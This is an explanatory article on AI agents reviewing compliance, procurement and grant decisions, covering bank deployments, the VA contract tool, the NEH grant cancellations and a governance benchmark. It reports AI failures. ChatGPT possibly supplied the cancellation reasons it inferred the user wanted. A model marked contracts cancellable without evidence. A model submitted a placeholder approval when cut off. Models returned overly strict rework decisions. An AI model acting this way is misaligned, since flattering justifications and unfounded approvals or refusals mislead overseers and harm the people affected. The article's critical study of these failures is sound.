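# AI agents as reviewers in governance and compliance decisions, and the risks of replacing human reviewers

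## What a review decision consists of, and what handing it to an AI agent means

Governance and compliance reviewers decide, under written rules, whether an organisation may go ahead with something it wants to do, such as buying software, paying an invoice, opening a customer's account or handing documents to a court. The reviewer reads the material, compares it with a policy and records a decision. Banks and software firms have begun to give parts of this work to AI agents, which are programs that run on a language model and can look things up and take actions as well as write text. These organisations differ greatly in how much of the decision they hand over, and their announcements often leave this unclear.

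### What reviewers do

Some reviewers read records that the organisation already holds. In a lawsuit, lawyers go through a company's emails to decide which the other side is entitled to see and which to withhold because they contain legal advice. An official answering a freedom-of-information request (a request from the public to see government records) decides whether to release each page, black out part of it, or withhold it under a legal exemption.

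In banking, software raises an alert when a payment looks like money laundering or fraud, and an analyst has to find out whether it is. *Hitting the Books*, an extract from Davenport and Miller's 2022 book, describes this job at DBS, the largest bank in Singapore. The analyst there follows up every alert, looking at the transaction, the customer's past behaviour and what the customer declared when the bank first checked their identity. At most banks, up to 98% of alerts turn out to be harmless. In Britain, the analyst then closes the alert, escalates it or sends a suspicious activity report to the National Crime Agency. Investigating alerts and writing them up accounts for most of the cost, according to The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (AML stands for anti-money-laundering).

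Other reviewers read material that comes from outside, mostly from suppliers. They do due diligence, checking who the supplier is, who owns it and whether it is under sanctions. They also read contracts, match invoices to orders and review evidence of security. The supplier wrote most of this material and wants approval, which creates a risk that is mostly absent when reviewers read old emails.

A large purchase usually passes through several specialist reviews, called gates, and the sequence of gates is the project's route. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026), a single-author preprint that argues for moving much of this work to software, describes eight kinds of gate. Procurement reviews the offers, the sanctions check and the cost over three years. Legal checks whether the required agreements exist and who may sign them. Security examines identity controls and known vulnerabilities. Other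 gates cover compliance, IT, architecture and technical readiness, and a final general gate combines the earlier opinions. All the gates work from the same file, but each applies its own policy, so they can reach different findings without duplicating each other.

### The parts of a review

Suppose a company with 400 employees wants to buy payroll software from a supplier that will hold every employee's salary, bank details and home address. The file contains an offer, a draft contract, a due-diligence questionnaire, a sanctions check and a security certificate. It lacks a data-processing agreement, the contract that governs how a supplier handles personal data on a customer's behalf. The company's policy forbids approval without a signed one.

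| Part | Payroll supplier | Transaction alert |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The supplier will hold personal data; no signed agreement exists | The payments, the customer's history and declared business |
| Policy | No approval without a signed data-processing agreement | The bank's written procedure for closing or reporting alerts |
| Decision | Suspend | Close, escalate or report |
| Findings | The agreement is missing | Repeated cash deposits just under the reporting threshold |
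| Required actions | The supplier signs the agreement; Legal checks it | Ask the customer where the cash came from |
| Supporting evidence | The file's index, and a contract clause citing an annex that nobody attached | The dated entries in the account history |
| Authority | The legal reviewer may suspend; only the head of Legal may waive the rule | The analyst may close; a senior officer files reports |

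The last row is the mandate, the written authority specifying which decisions a reviewer may put into effect. Canale builds the same elements into what he calls a review contract. The organisation fixes in advance what evidence and tools the reviewer may use, which version of the policy applies, what the mandate covers and what an acceptable output looks like. He allows five decisions: go, go with reservations, rework (the proposal itself must change), suspension (something else has to arrive first) and no-go, which can be the result of a good review.

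These parts can go wrong separately. A reviewer who suspends the payroll purchase because of an imaginary sanctions problem makes the right decision for a false reason, and the supplier will waste a week disproving it. A junior reviewer who waives the agreement exceeds their authority, even if the head of Legal would also have waived it. A score that counts only correct decisions therefore leaves out much of what the organisation needs from a review.

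Reviewing is only one of the jobs involved in a decision. Someone assembles the file, someone examines it, someone makes the decision effective, and someone then follows up with the supplier for a signature. An agent that takes over the examination leaves the other three jobs to be done, and in a small company one person may have been doing all four.

### Counting the errors

The worst error in the payroll case is to approve the purchase. This is a false approval, meaning that a case proceeds when the policy required correction, suspension or refusal. In alert work, the equivalent is closing an alert that the bank should have reported.

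A missed finding is a defect that the review should have recorded but did not. It can happen without a false approval. Suppose the security certificate has also expired, and the reviewer suspends the purchase over the missing agreement without noticing the certificate. Suspending the purchase is correct, but when the signed agreement arrives, the suspension ends and the payroll data of 400 people goes to a supplier whose security has not been certified since last year.

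A wrongful refusal is the opposite error, in which the reviewer stops a case that the policy would have allowed. Suspending the purchase would have been a wrongful refusal if the agreement had already been in the file, as a contract annex that the reviewer never opened.

Two ratios summarise how well a reviewer finds things. Recall is the share of the items that should have been found that the reviewer did find. Precision is the share of the items the reviewer flagged that were flagged correctly. Say that an experienced lawyer, whose answer serves as the reference decision, lists four findings in the payroll file:

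- the data-processing agreement is missing;
- the security certificate has expired;
- the contract has no clause on getting the data back when it ends;
- nobody signed the questionnaire.

An agent reads the same file and flags five points. Three match points on the lawyer's list of four. The other two are wrong. The agent reports that the sanctions check is missing and that the price exceeds the budget, but the check is in the file and the price is within budget. The agent's recall is 3 out of 4, or 75%, and its precision is 3 out of 5, or 60%.

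You can't tell from either number which finding the agent missed. If it was the unsigned questionnaire, an email can fix the omission. If it was the data-processing agreement, and the agent treats the other points as conditions to sort out later, the result is a false approval, even though recall is still 75%. The lawyer can also be wrong, in which case the agent is marked down for a correct answer.

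Plain accuracy is an even worse measure when real problems are rare. Davenport and Miller put the upper end of the false alarm rate at 98%, which would leave 20 alerts in 1,000 that deserve a report. An agent that closed all 1,000 without reading them would be right 98% of the time, but its recall would be zero. A headline like PYMNTS's *Incore Bank’s AI Hits 99% Accuracy on KYC Checks* is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a correct answer and how many customers the bank should have turned away. (KYC, or "know your customer", is the identity and risk check on a bank's clients.)

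### Language models, agents and rule engines

A rule engine is ordinary software that applies explicit rules to structured facts. If the field "agreement signed" holds "no", it suspends the case, and it does so every time. It cannot detect that the field is wrong. Banks used rule engines long before language models existed, and at DBS a rule engine raises the alerts that the analysts investigate.

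A language model takes in text and produces text. It can read the supplier's eleven-page "Data Protection Statement" and identify it as a marketing document that contains no binding commitments. A rule that checks a field would not catch this. The model can also misread the document or give a different answer on a second run. On its own, it works only from the text it is given.

An agent is a language model with tools and permission to use them over several steps. It might search the contract archive for a missing annex, query the sanctions database, write the findings into the case record and, if the organisation lets it, set the status to "approved". An agent that can set that status can spend the company's money as well as help with writing.

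Real systems mix these. Canale proposes that a rule engine apply any threshold someone can write down, an agent look into discrepancies in the prose, and a separate service check the mandate before a decision takes effect. This division seems sensible, but it means that "the agent approved it" may describe a model's judgment, a rule's output or both, and anyone assessing such a system needs to find out which.

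### Three ways to divide the decision

An organisation can have the agent gather the records, write up the findings and propose a decision, such as a suspension, which takes effect only if a person confirms it. It can also let the agent decide and have a person re-read a sample of its decisions afterwards. Or it can let the agent decide alone, so that nobody looks at a case unless something prompts them to.

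The arrangements differ in when someone can catch a false approval. If the agent doesn't notice that the data-processing agreement is missing and a person makes the decision, that person can catch the error before the company signs. If a person samples 5% of the decisions at random, they never see 19 out of 20 such errors on average, and they find the other one only after the approval has taken effect. If the agent decides alone, the company probably finds out from an auditor or a data breach.

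Organisations often set up the automated process to pass some cases, called exceptions, to a person for full handling. This helps with cases that the system flags as difficult, but not with a false approval that the agent makes with full confidence, because that case is never passed on. Random sampling can catch such an error, so it is worth continuing even where the exceptions seem to be working.

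"The agent drafts and a person decides" can also describe very different arrangements. Canale calls it assistance when an agent produces a draft for someone to redo, but few buyers want to pay for a draft and then redo it. Madhu Nadig of Flagright, a company that sells such agents, says in PYMNTS's *AI Forensics Takes Aim at Compliance Gridlock* that they can cut the average alert investigation from about five minutes to perhaps one. An analyst with one minute is reading the agent's summary. Whether the analyst is still deciding depends on how often they disagree with the agent and how often they turn out to be right, and Nadig's estimate of time saved doesn't measure either.

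The word "agentic" does not show which of the three arrangements is in use. McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* defines it as technology that lets agents carry out tasks and make decisions autonomously "(with human oversight)", which fits at least two of the three.

### Who says what about use in 2025 and 2026

Most of the organisations that have spoken publicly say that people still make the decisions. In May 2026 Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that AI does most of the repetitive part of the company's rebuilt compliance work, but "humans still validate every outcome". Bitcoinist's *Coinbase CEO Says AI Made Compliance Workflows 90% Faster*, which quotes the post, reports that Coinbase had announced about 700 layoffs that month and that Armstrong gave AI as one of two reasons. In a McKinsey report summarised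 in The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*, Hans-Georg Beyer, Commerzbank's chief credit risk officer, likewise says that "all judgments remain with our team".

Amalgamated Bank in the United States is deploying an agent from the banking-software company FIS. The agent runs on Anthropic's Claude models. An analyst must explicitly confirm each case before it closes, according to The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026). The Australian financial group AMP is an early user of a similar system from the outsourcing firm Genpact, and analysts also make the final decision there, according to The Paypers' *Genpact launches banking analyst suite for AML reviews*. Incore, the Swiss bank with the 99% headline, is testing how much of a customer check agents can do before a person makes the final decision.

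The savings claimed for these systems deserve some suspicion. Amalgamated projects that its deeper investigations will take about 98% less time, which would cut a five-hour case to six minutes. It based that figure on a comparison between its current work and what it expects the agent to do. Genpact expects to save up to 80% of handling time. McKinsey, which advises banks on such projects and so has its own interest, says it has seen reductions of just over 40% in practice. If the higher figures came true, the person who confirms each case would have very little time to disagree.

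Other statements don't specify how the work is divided between agents and people. First National Bank of Omaha says its agents halve the time needed to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts (Crosman, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, June 2026), but that figure doesn't show who closes the alert. Goldman Sachs told CNBC in February 2026 that it had spent six months building agents with Anthropic for accounting and for client due diligence and onboarding. The work was at an early stage and had no launch date, according to Newsmax's *Goldman Sachs, Anthropic Team Up to Automate Banking* (2026).

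Starling Bank, in Britain, goes furthest, with an agent that investigates an alert, writes the audit trail and issues a decision, all within 17 seconds. The Paypers notes that the bank has not made public how many alerts there are, what share of them are false or how far people review the agent's decisions. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether staff check a sample of the decisions, confirm each one or leave the agent to decide alone. In 2024 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Starling £28,959,426 for failings in its sanctions screening and for repeatedly opening accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing not to. Until early 2023 the bank had screened customers against only part of the UK sanctions list. An agent that investigates alerts would not have fixed this, because it works only on the alerts that the screening software raises.

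Vendors claim their products can do more than their named customers report. Flagright offers full autonomy for low-risk alerts. In June 2026 another vendor, Shield, announced an agent that the headline described as "designed to close compliance alerts autonomously" (O'Bannon, 2026, *Shield Introduces the First Governed AI Agent Designed to Close Compliance Alerts*).

The boldest plan for reviewing projects, as opposed to alerts, comes from the consultancy Deloitte. *Automating Agentic AI Governance for Banks* proposes that "Risk Agents" should make most of the risk determinations when a bank wants to deploy a new AI agent, and should escalate exceptional cases to human reviewers. People would still judge very high-risk uses and remain accountable for what the Risk Agents decide. Deloitte names no bank that works this way. It offers a useful test of readiness, which is whether a human reviewer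 could decide from the written specification alone, without going back to the person who proposed the project, because an agent cannot decide from a specification that is insufficient for a human.

Public bodies are also starting to use AI in reviews. In the United States, government staff used language models in 2025 to help pick contracts and grants to cancel. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, described more cautious plans in a speech of 24 June 2026, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*. PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026) reports him saying that the regulator was exploring agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, alongside supervisory judgment. The FCA's 2026/27 work programme also includes using generative AI to help triage what firms send in. The appeal is obvious, because the FCA already regulates roughly 35,500 firms and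 is about to take on the anti-money-laundering supervision of some 60,000 more businesses. But triage is also a form of decision. If software ranks the firms and investigators only ever reach the top of the list, the software has in effect closed the cases at the bottom without anyone recording a reason.

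## Whether the agent has the facts the decision needs

An agent can apply a policy correctly and still make the wrong decision because it lacks a fact. Suppose the payroll supplier signed the data-processing agreement, but the signed copy is in a contract archive that the agent has no permission to search. The agent reads everything it can open, finds no agreement and suspends the purchase. A better model with the same access would do the same, because nothing it can read shows that the supplier signed.

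### Two cases that look the same

Canale states that no reviewer can guarantee a right answer on two cases if the policy, the mandate and the material the reviewer may consult are the same in both, but no single decision is acceptable in both. This applies to people as well as software.

The proof relies on the fact that a reviewer can only respond to what it sees. If two cases present the same material but need different decisions, a reviewer that always treats the same material in the same way will get at least one of them wrong. A language model's answers can vary from run to run, but the odds of each answer are still the same for both cases. Suppose a model approves on 70% of runs and requires rework on the other 30%. It is then right 70% of the time on the case that deserves approval and 30% of the time on the case that needs rework. A guarantee would require 100% on each, but the two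 figures can't add up to more than 100%. Running the model again or taking a vote among several copies doesn't help, because the result still depends only on the same material.

Canale's example uses two versions of an invented project. Each version has 26 Word documents, and the text extracted from them is identical in both versions. The supplier's due-diligence status is recorded in a separate data table (a CSV file), and changing that status changes the reference decision from approval to rework. Neither an agent nor a lawyer can reliably get both versions right from the Word documents alone.

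Canale built the example to prove the point, so it doesn't show how often real files have this gap. The gap could arise when a project team connects the agent to the folder containing the documents, but the status that matters is in the purchasing department's database. An experienced human reviewer might phone a colleague in purchasing to find out. The call adds to the material, so the proposition no longer applies. If an agent takes over the review and nobody replaces the phone call, the organisation loses a source of facts that it may never have written down.

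The organisation can fix the problem either by giving the agent the data file or by changing what counts as an acceptable answer. If the policy accepts a justified request for the due-diligence status, that answer is acceptable in both versions and the proof no longer holds. Abstention, a permitted refusal to decide, is therefore very important in the design of these systems.

But as Canale points out, a system that escalates every case may avoid unauthorised approvals while doing almost none of the review. The organisation therefore needs to specify which missing facts justify a request and count how often the agent makes one.

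The proposition also suggests an easy check. An organization can take a file, change one fact that ought to change the decision, and see whether the material that reaches the agent changes too. If it doesn't, there is no point in comparing models yet. High benchmark scores don't show that an agent will have the facts it needs either, because in Canale's own benchmark, DGF-Bench, the agents receive the relevant facts as structured data and don't have to find them in messy documents.

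### How facts go missing

Most gaps are less tidy than a status in the wrong file. The table shows six common ones, using the payroll purchase.

| Gap | Example | What a sound system does |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated input | The software passes on the first 10 pages of a 60-page contract, and the clause on returning data is on page 41 | Reports how much it read and treats the remaining pages as unread |
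| Unread attachment | The contract refers to an annex that the agent never opened | Lists every document that the file cites, and opens or requests each one |
| No access rights | A search of the archive returns nothing because the agent lacks permission | Reports that it could not look, and asks for access |
| Stale version | The agent reads a draft from March, but the parties signed a different text in May | Records the version it used and checks for a later one |
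| Conflicting sources | The questionnaire puts all data in Ireland, but the contract lists a support centre in India | Shows both passages and refers the conflict to a person, unless a written rule settles it |
| Invented value | The agent enters a price that appears nowhere in the file | Leaves the field empty and reports that it found no price |

A model often can't detect missing information by itself, and telling it to be careful won't fix this. A contract cut off after ten pages looks like a ten-page contract, unless it breaks off mid-sentence. The software that cut the text has access to its full length, so it has to pass that information to the model. Similarly, if a search tool returns an empty list both when a document doesn't exist and when the agent lacks permission to see it, the model can't tell which is the case.

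Canale proposes having separate, ordinary software supply the facts. For each fact, the software would copy the value into the record along with the case number, the source's version, the location in that source and the time. The model would not have to retype figures, which removes one opportunity for error. The software would also report any source that was outdated or unavailable, because a plausible guess would hide the gap from the next gate.

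A correctly copied figure can still be the wrong figure, such as the supplier's price from an earlier offer. A person or a system has to check that the cited passage exists and that it supports the finding.

A contract can also change during a review. If the supplier sends a new draft on Thursday while the agent is still reviewing Monday's, the organisation could have the agent finish reviewing Monday's draft, repeat only the checks that the changes affect, or start again. Canale recommends that the organisation choose between these options in advance, because otherwise an approval may apply to a version that won't be signed.

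Conflicting sources are harder to handle than missing facts, because the agent has several answers to choose from. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) proposes a method for makers of heating and cooling equipment, whose manuals, sensor data and repair notes don't always agree. Several agents each examine one type of evidence. For example, one might read the equipment manual while another checks whether a document revision applies to the machine. The agents submit arguments for or against each possible answer, each with a source and a score, and software combines the scores. A person can then reject, edit or add arguments, and the software recalculates the result, which takes effect only after the person has finished.

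In Akhtar and Freeman's invented warranty case, a faulty sensor scores highest before the human review and a faulty linkage scores highest after it. The person can therefore overturn the agents' answer, but the example is not evidence that the final answer is more often correct. Akhtar and Freeman picked the starting scores by hand to illustrate the method, and they report no test of whether it improves decisions. Akhtar works for MongoDB, whose database the published software uses.

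Two of their rules make sense even without the scoring system. The agent should draw no argument from a source that doesn't apply to the item or revision under review, and it shouldn't treat a lack of evidence for one answer as evidence for another. If it can't find out whether the payroll supplier is certified, it shouldn't conclude that the supplier is uncertified or assume that it is certified. A tool that the US government used in 2025 made this mistake.

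### The Veterans Affairs contracts

In February 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, had about 76,000. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office that Elon Musk then ran, assigned the VA review to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government. He finished the first version of an AI tool for the review on his second day. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, obtained the tool's code and the list of contracts it flagged, and published its findings in June 2025. There is little dispute about what the tool did, because Lavingia had already posted the code online and gave the reporters an interview.

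The tool showed the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. By then, OpenAI's models could accept more than 50 times as much, but Lavingia told ProPublica that he had to use an older one that the VA already had under contract. The first few pages of a government contract contain only a sparse summary of the work.

The model first extracted details such as the contract number and total value, then decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. He told it to mark as munchable anything that didn't directly support patient care. The instructions didn't define terms such as "necessary consultant". They also required the model to judge whether prices were reasonable, but didn't include what the government normally pays.

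The tool wrongly extracted a value of $34 million for each of around 1,100 contracts, some of which were worth as little as $35,000. Sometimes the model had picked an irrelevant number from the page, and sometimes it had received an outdated version of the contract. The correct values were available in USASpending, a public database of federal spending, so the model didn't need to extract them. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected these errors.

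In one case the model answered "not found" for every field. The review should have ended there with a request for the document, but the model marked the contract as "munchable" on the grounds that it had no evidence of "essential medical procedures or direct clinical support". The contract paid for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients safely.

Missing facts also caused the model to miss contracts it should have flagged, and these errors are harder to spot. The model was instructed to flag contracts connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), but it flagged very few for that reason. Procurement experts told ProPublica that the first few pages of a contract were very unlikely to mention DEI. Someone who saw only the results might have concluded that the VA had hardly any DEI contracts, when the model had not been given the pages that would mention DEI.

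Some mistakes came from a bad rule and a lack of information about how a hospital works, rather than from missing text. The model interpreted a contract for internet service at VA offices well enough, but flagged it because the service was several steps removed from patient care. ProPublica also found that when DOGE staff clarified the instructions in response to past errors, they only addressed cases where the model had flagged too few contracts.

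The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and Lavingia passed the list to VA employees. He said that nobody cancelled a contract "without human review", and the VA's press secretary described several rounds of review by contracting experts and senior staff. ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that the VA had cancelled by the time of publication, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. The tool may not have caused these cancellations, since the VA had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in all and may have had other reasons.

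The value of the human review is also hard to judge. Many people inside the VA said they couldn't tell who made the final decisions. Earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived, staff defending a contract sometimes had only hours to reply, and one internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. If the later review worked the same way, the reviewers had even less text to go on than the model. Two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Angus King, asked the VA's inspector general to investigate the cancellations and their effects on veterans, according to ProPublica.

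### The humanities grants

More is known about the review at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) because the people who conducted it had to testify in a lawsuit. The NEH is a federal agency that funds research and public projects in fields such as history and literature. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) described how two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, chose which grants to cancel.

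NEH staff had rated each grant made under President Biden as "low", "medium", "high" or "not applicable", according to how closely it seemed to relate to DEI and similar subjects. Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those rated "not applicable". For each one, he gave ChatGPT the short description from the agency's spreadsheet and asked whether the grant related "at all to DEI". He told it to start with yes or no and to give an explanation in under 120 characters.

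The model received nothing else. The NEH had the full applications and its staff's assessments, but Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox didn't look at them or at the projects' websites. He considered the spreadsheet description "thorough". Fox didn't define DEI for ChatGPT and admitted he was unsure how it interpreted the term.

Some of the answers were absurd. One project examined how the plastics industry persuaded cities to change their building codes between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered yes, and its explanation only restated the project's description and added the tag "#DEI". It also answered yes for a project to digitise flap books, which are old medical books with moving parts, because the work would promote "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

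The wording of the question explains much of the result. Almost anything about people or culture relates to DEI "at all", and ChatGPT had no definition of DEI to narrow that phrase. It is also possible, as McMahon conjectures, that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel, and supplied them. A sound system would have refused to classify anything until someone defined DEI, and would then have asked for the application whenever the description didn't give enough information to decide.

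Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings and sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the explanations. He still noticed that some made no sense, and on 1 April he asked DOGE to spare the grants whose own "DEI rationale" showed no connection to DEI. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request. DOGE then sent the termination letters and typed McDonald's signature on them.

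A more accurate model probably wouldn't have saved many grants. DOGE's lists contained about 1,477 grants to cancel, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. Adam Wolfson, another senior NEH official, testified that Fox and Cavanaugh had made clear they also wanted to cancel grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities. A "no" from ChatGPT did little to protect a grant, though the explanations made the outcome look like the result of a review.

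The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, with nothing on the selection criteria or the use of AI. After McMahon ordered it to supply the rest, it produced about 3,700 more. Until then the court couldn't tell what anyone had looked at before cancelling a grant, so it couldn't check whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the grant recipients. She held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's free-speech protection and the Fifth Amendment's equal-protection guarantee, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. None of these holdings forbids an agency from using a language model in a review. McMahon also rejected the government's suggestion that the judgments about DEI were ChatGPT's and not its own, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were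 unconstitutional*.

The judge ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters but did not require it to pay the money immediately. CBS News reports that she also barred it from enforcing the cancellations. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's database entry on one of the two joined lawsuits, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, lists the case as ongoing. The scholarly associations behind the other lawsuit are pursuing a separate appeal over closed NEH offices and programmes. ACLS (2026), one of those associations, said the appeals court would hear it on 29 May 2026.

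## How reliably agents apply written rules to a project or supplier file

Even with the payroll supplier's complete file, a correct record of every fact that matters and a clear policy, an agent can overlook a rule, combine two rules wrongly or write a report that doesn't support its decision. Canale built DGF-Bench to measure how often this happens when the facts and rules are about as clear as they could be.

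### How DGF-Bench works

A program generated 300 fictional projects, 100 for each of three routes. On the Buy route a company purchases a product, on the Integrate route it connects systems, and on the Build route it develops an application. Each Buy or Integrate project has six gates and each Build project has five, for a total of 1,700. Together the routes cover all eight of Canale's kinds of gate.

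The program first set the facts of each project, such as its budget, its number of users and the sensitivity of its data. It then filled in templates to produce a project charter, supplier offers, network diagrams and test results, and could leave out a piece of evidence or make it outdated or inconsistent. Canale balanced the sample so that all five possible decisions, from go to no-go, came up often, though a real company's projects wouldn't be spread so evenly.

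The agents had an easier job than most human reviewers because they received each policy as executable rules (code that specifies exactly when a finding applies), along with a table of authoritative facts about the project. They could also open documents, query simulated company records, request evidence and look up their mandate. At each gate, the agent submitted a decision, its findings, the required actions and quotations from the evidence. It continued to the end of the route even after a no-go decision, and at later gates it received its own earlier reviews, including any mistakes.

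Under the strict scoring, an agent passes a gate only if it makes the correct decision, lists exactly the right findings and actions, correctly records whether the decision was authorised, and supports its findings with exact quotations from material it read. A correct refusal counts as a pass. An agent that suspended the payroll purchase over the missing agreement but overlooked the expired security certificate would fail, even though suspension was the right decision. To complete a route, an agent has to pass every gate on it.

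### The scores

On 22 and 23 September 2026, Canale ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the Chinese company DeepSeek's v4.1 Flash. All three are smaller and cheaper than their makers' best models. He also ran a rule engine on the same projects.

| Result | Gemini | Luna | DeepSeek | Rule engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 100% | 98.1% | 95.2% | 100% |
| Gates passed under strict scoring | 94.98% | 83.29% | 74.18% | 100% |
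| Complete routes | 76.92% | 42.33% | 24.67% | 100% |
| False approvals | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Critical findings missed | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Projects passed on all three repeat runs | 9 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 | Not repeated |

(Gemini's figures cover 299 projects, because one of its runs broke off with a technical error.)

The pass rate is much lower for routes than for gates because one failed gate fails the whole route. If failures were spread randomly across gates, a model that passes 83.29% of them would complete about 36% of the routes. Luna completed 42.33%, so its failures were somewhat concentrated in the same projects.

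The false approvals matter most. Luna approved a project at the legal gate although the data-processing agreement was missing, which is the error to fear in the payroll case. There was one such error in 1,700 gates, but the rate must be higher among the gates where the rules required a stop, because only those gates can produce a false approval.

Luna made 32 wrong decisions and DeepSeek made 81. Only one of each model's errors was a false approval. Nearly all the others were too strict, chose the wrong kind of stop or confused a plain go with a conditional one. These errors are safer than false approvals, but a supplier that receives "rework" when it only had to send a signed form may spend weeks rewriting its offer.

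### Right decisions with rejected quotations

The gap between decisions and strict scores is widest in procurement. Luna made the right procurement decision 96% of the time but passed only 33% of the procurement gates. DeepSeek made the right decision 97% of the time and passed 43% of the gates. Procurement occurs only on the Buy route, and it lowered that route's completion rate. Luna completed 20 of 100 Buy routes, compared with 55 of 100 Build routes.

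Most of these failures came from the quotations. Canale examined 127 procurement reviews, across the three models, that had failed on evidence. The agents had opened every source they cited. The scoring required a quotation from the table of authoritative facts, but DeepSeek sometimes quoted the same fact from the underlying data file. Of 26 quotations rejected for this reason, 25 were accurate word for word.

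Other quotations had more serious faults. Some left out the deciding field, as if a reviewer had quoted a supplier's price but not the limit it exceeded. Others combined values from different records into one quotation. An auditor could reasonably reject both kinds, because neither shows what the agent claims.

A fictional project called Meridian shows how harsh the scoring can be. Gemini found that the design lacked a required API gateway (software that controls how other programs connect to a system) and that the measured delay was 55 milliseconds against a target of 20. It correctly required rework and gave the right findings and actions. But it failed the gate because its quotation listed the two gateway fields in the opposite order from the record, although both values were correct.

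Because few companies would care about the order of two fields, Canale rescored the failures with a looser rule that accepts reordered fields and equivalent ways of writing a number. Gemini's share of gates passed rose from 94.98% to 99.06%, and its share of complete routes from 76.92% to 94.98%. Luna's share of complete routes rose only from 42.33% to 48%, and DeepSeek's from 24.67% to about 28%. Formatting explains most of Gemini's shortfall but only a small part of Luna's and DeepSeek's.

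He chose the looser rule after seeing the results, so the higher figures are less certain. When he applied it to a later set of runs, it reversed only four of Gemini's ten evidence failures, compared with 69 of 85 in the original set.

Canale's proposal to have ordinary software copy the facts into the record would prevent reordered fields and merged records.

### The same project on another run

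Canale also tested whether the agents could repeat their successes. He picked 15 of the projects at random, five per route, and ran each model on them three more times. Gemini completed the route in 35 of its 45 runs, Luna in 19 and DeepSeek in 11. But Gemini completed it in all three runs on only nine of the 15 projects, Luna on three and DeepSeek on none.

Gemini's result varied from run to run on five projects, Luna's on six and DeepSeek's on eight, even though Canale had set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose each word, to zero. Several hosting companies served the DeepSeek model, so differences between their systems may explain some of its variation. DeepSeek passed no project three times in a row, but 15 projects are too few to prove that it never could. None of the repeat runs produced a false approval or missed a critical finding.

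A company that tests an agent once on each file learns the agent's average score, but not which files it handles reliably. If a supplier resubmits an unchanged file and gets a different answer, the supplier has good grounds to complain, whichever answer was right.

DeepSeek's one false approval in the original runs occurred when the test software forced a run to end and required a final answer. The model submitted a placeholder "go", although the project had overlapping network addresses, for which the policy required a no-go. The software around the agent could prevent this error. It should record a review that times out or runs out of steps as unfinished and keep the gate closed, because a placeholder approval looks the same in the record as one the agent reached by reasoning.

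### Conditions lost between gates

When a project passes a gate on a condition, that condition has to stay on record through the later gates. In another of Canale's fictional projects, Falcon, a company was building a web portal for its HR suppliers. At the technical readiness gate, Gemini found that the runbook, the written instructions for the staff who operate the system, was still a draft. Its mandate allowed conditional approval, so it chose "go with reservations" and required someone to approve the runbook before launch. The finding correctly stayed open in the record.

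The general gate then returned a plain "go", which the benchmark counted as correct. Someone who looked only at that last decision wouldn't know the runbook was unfinished. The condition has an effect only if the record passed along the route includes it and someone acts on it.

A condition attached to an approval can be lost if the software passes on the decision without the findings, if a model summarising the earlier reviews leaves the condition out, or if a later reviewer takes "approved" to mean that someone has dealt with it. Canale gives the example of an architecture review that accepts a design only if the team adds a private endpoint, a connection that keeps traffic off the public internet. A security reviewer who sees only the approval may assess a protection that doesn't exist. The record needs to include the condition, who is responsible for it and whether they have met it.

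The agents had trouble with the general gate, which combines the earlier reviews. Luna passed 61.67% of these gates, DeepSeek 68.67% and Gemini 87.96%. In one case, Luna's general review missed a no-go from an earlier gate. It's unclear from the scores how often lost conditions caused a failure, because a general review can also fail through an earlier mistake or a new one. The benchmark also checks only that a conditional approval contains some text as its condition, so "fix later" would pass.

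Canale proposes a test that he hasn't yet run. The organisation puts one unresolved condition into a file, sends the file through the whole route, and checks that the condition stays open until the evidence needed to close it arrives. The test seems worth running even where every reviewer is human.

### What the rule engine's perfect score means

The rule engine read the same table of facts, ran the same policy code and passed all 1,700 gates. It had a small advantage because it could quote the whole table, while the models had limited output length. But it passed mainly because the program that defined the policies also determined the reference decisions, so software that follows the policies exactly is bound to match those decisions.

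The result shows that little of this task needs a language model, which may add nothing where the facts and rules are already formal. Once someone has recorded the facts of the payroll purchase, a one-line rule can suspend it, and a model that makes the same decision adds cost and a chance of error. Gemini's runs cost $71.88, about 24 cents per project, and Luna's cost $5.05, while the rule engine needed no model calls.

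Calculating a tax return is closely parallel to applying written rules to a project or supplier file. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) compared language models with the conventional tax engine of the company Column Tax, using the engine's output as the 100% baseline. A return counted as correct only if every line matched, because the US tax authority expects the whole return to be right.

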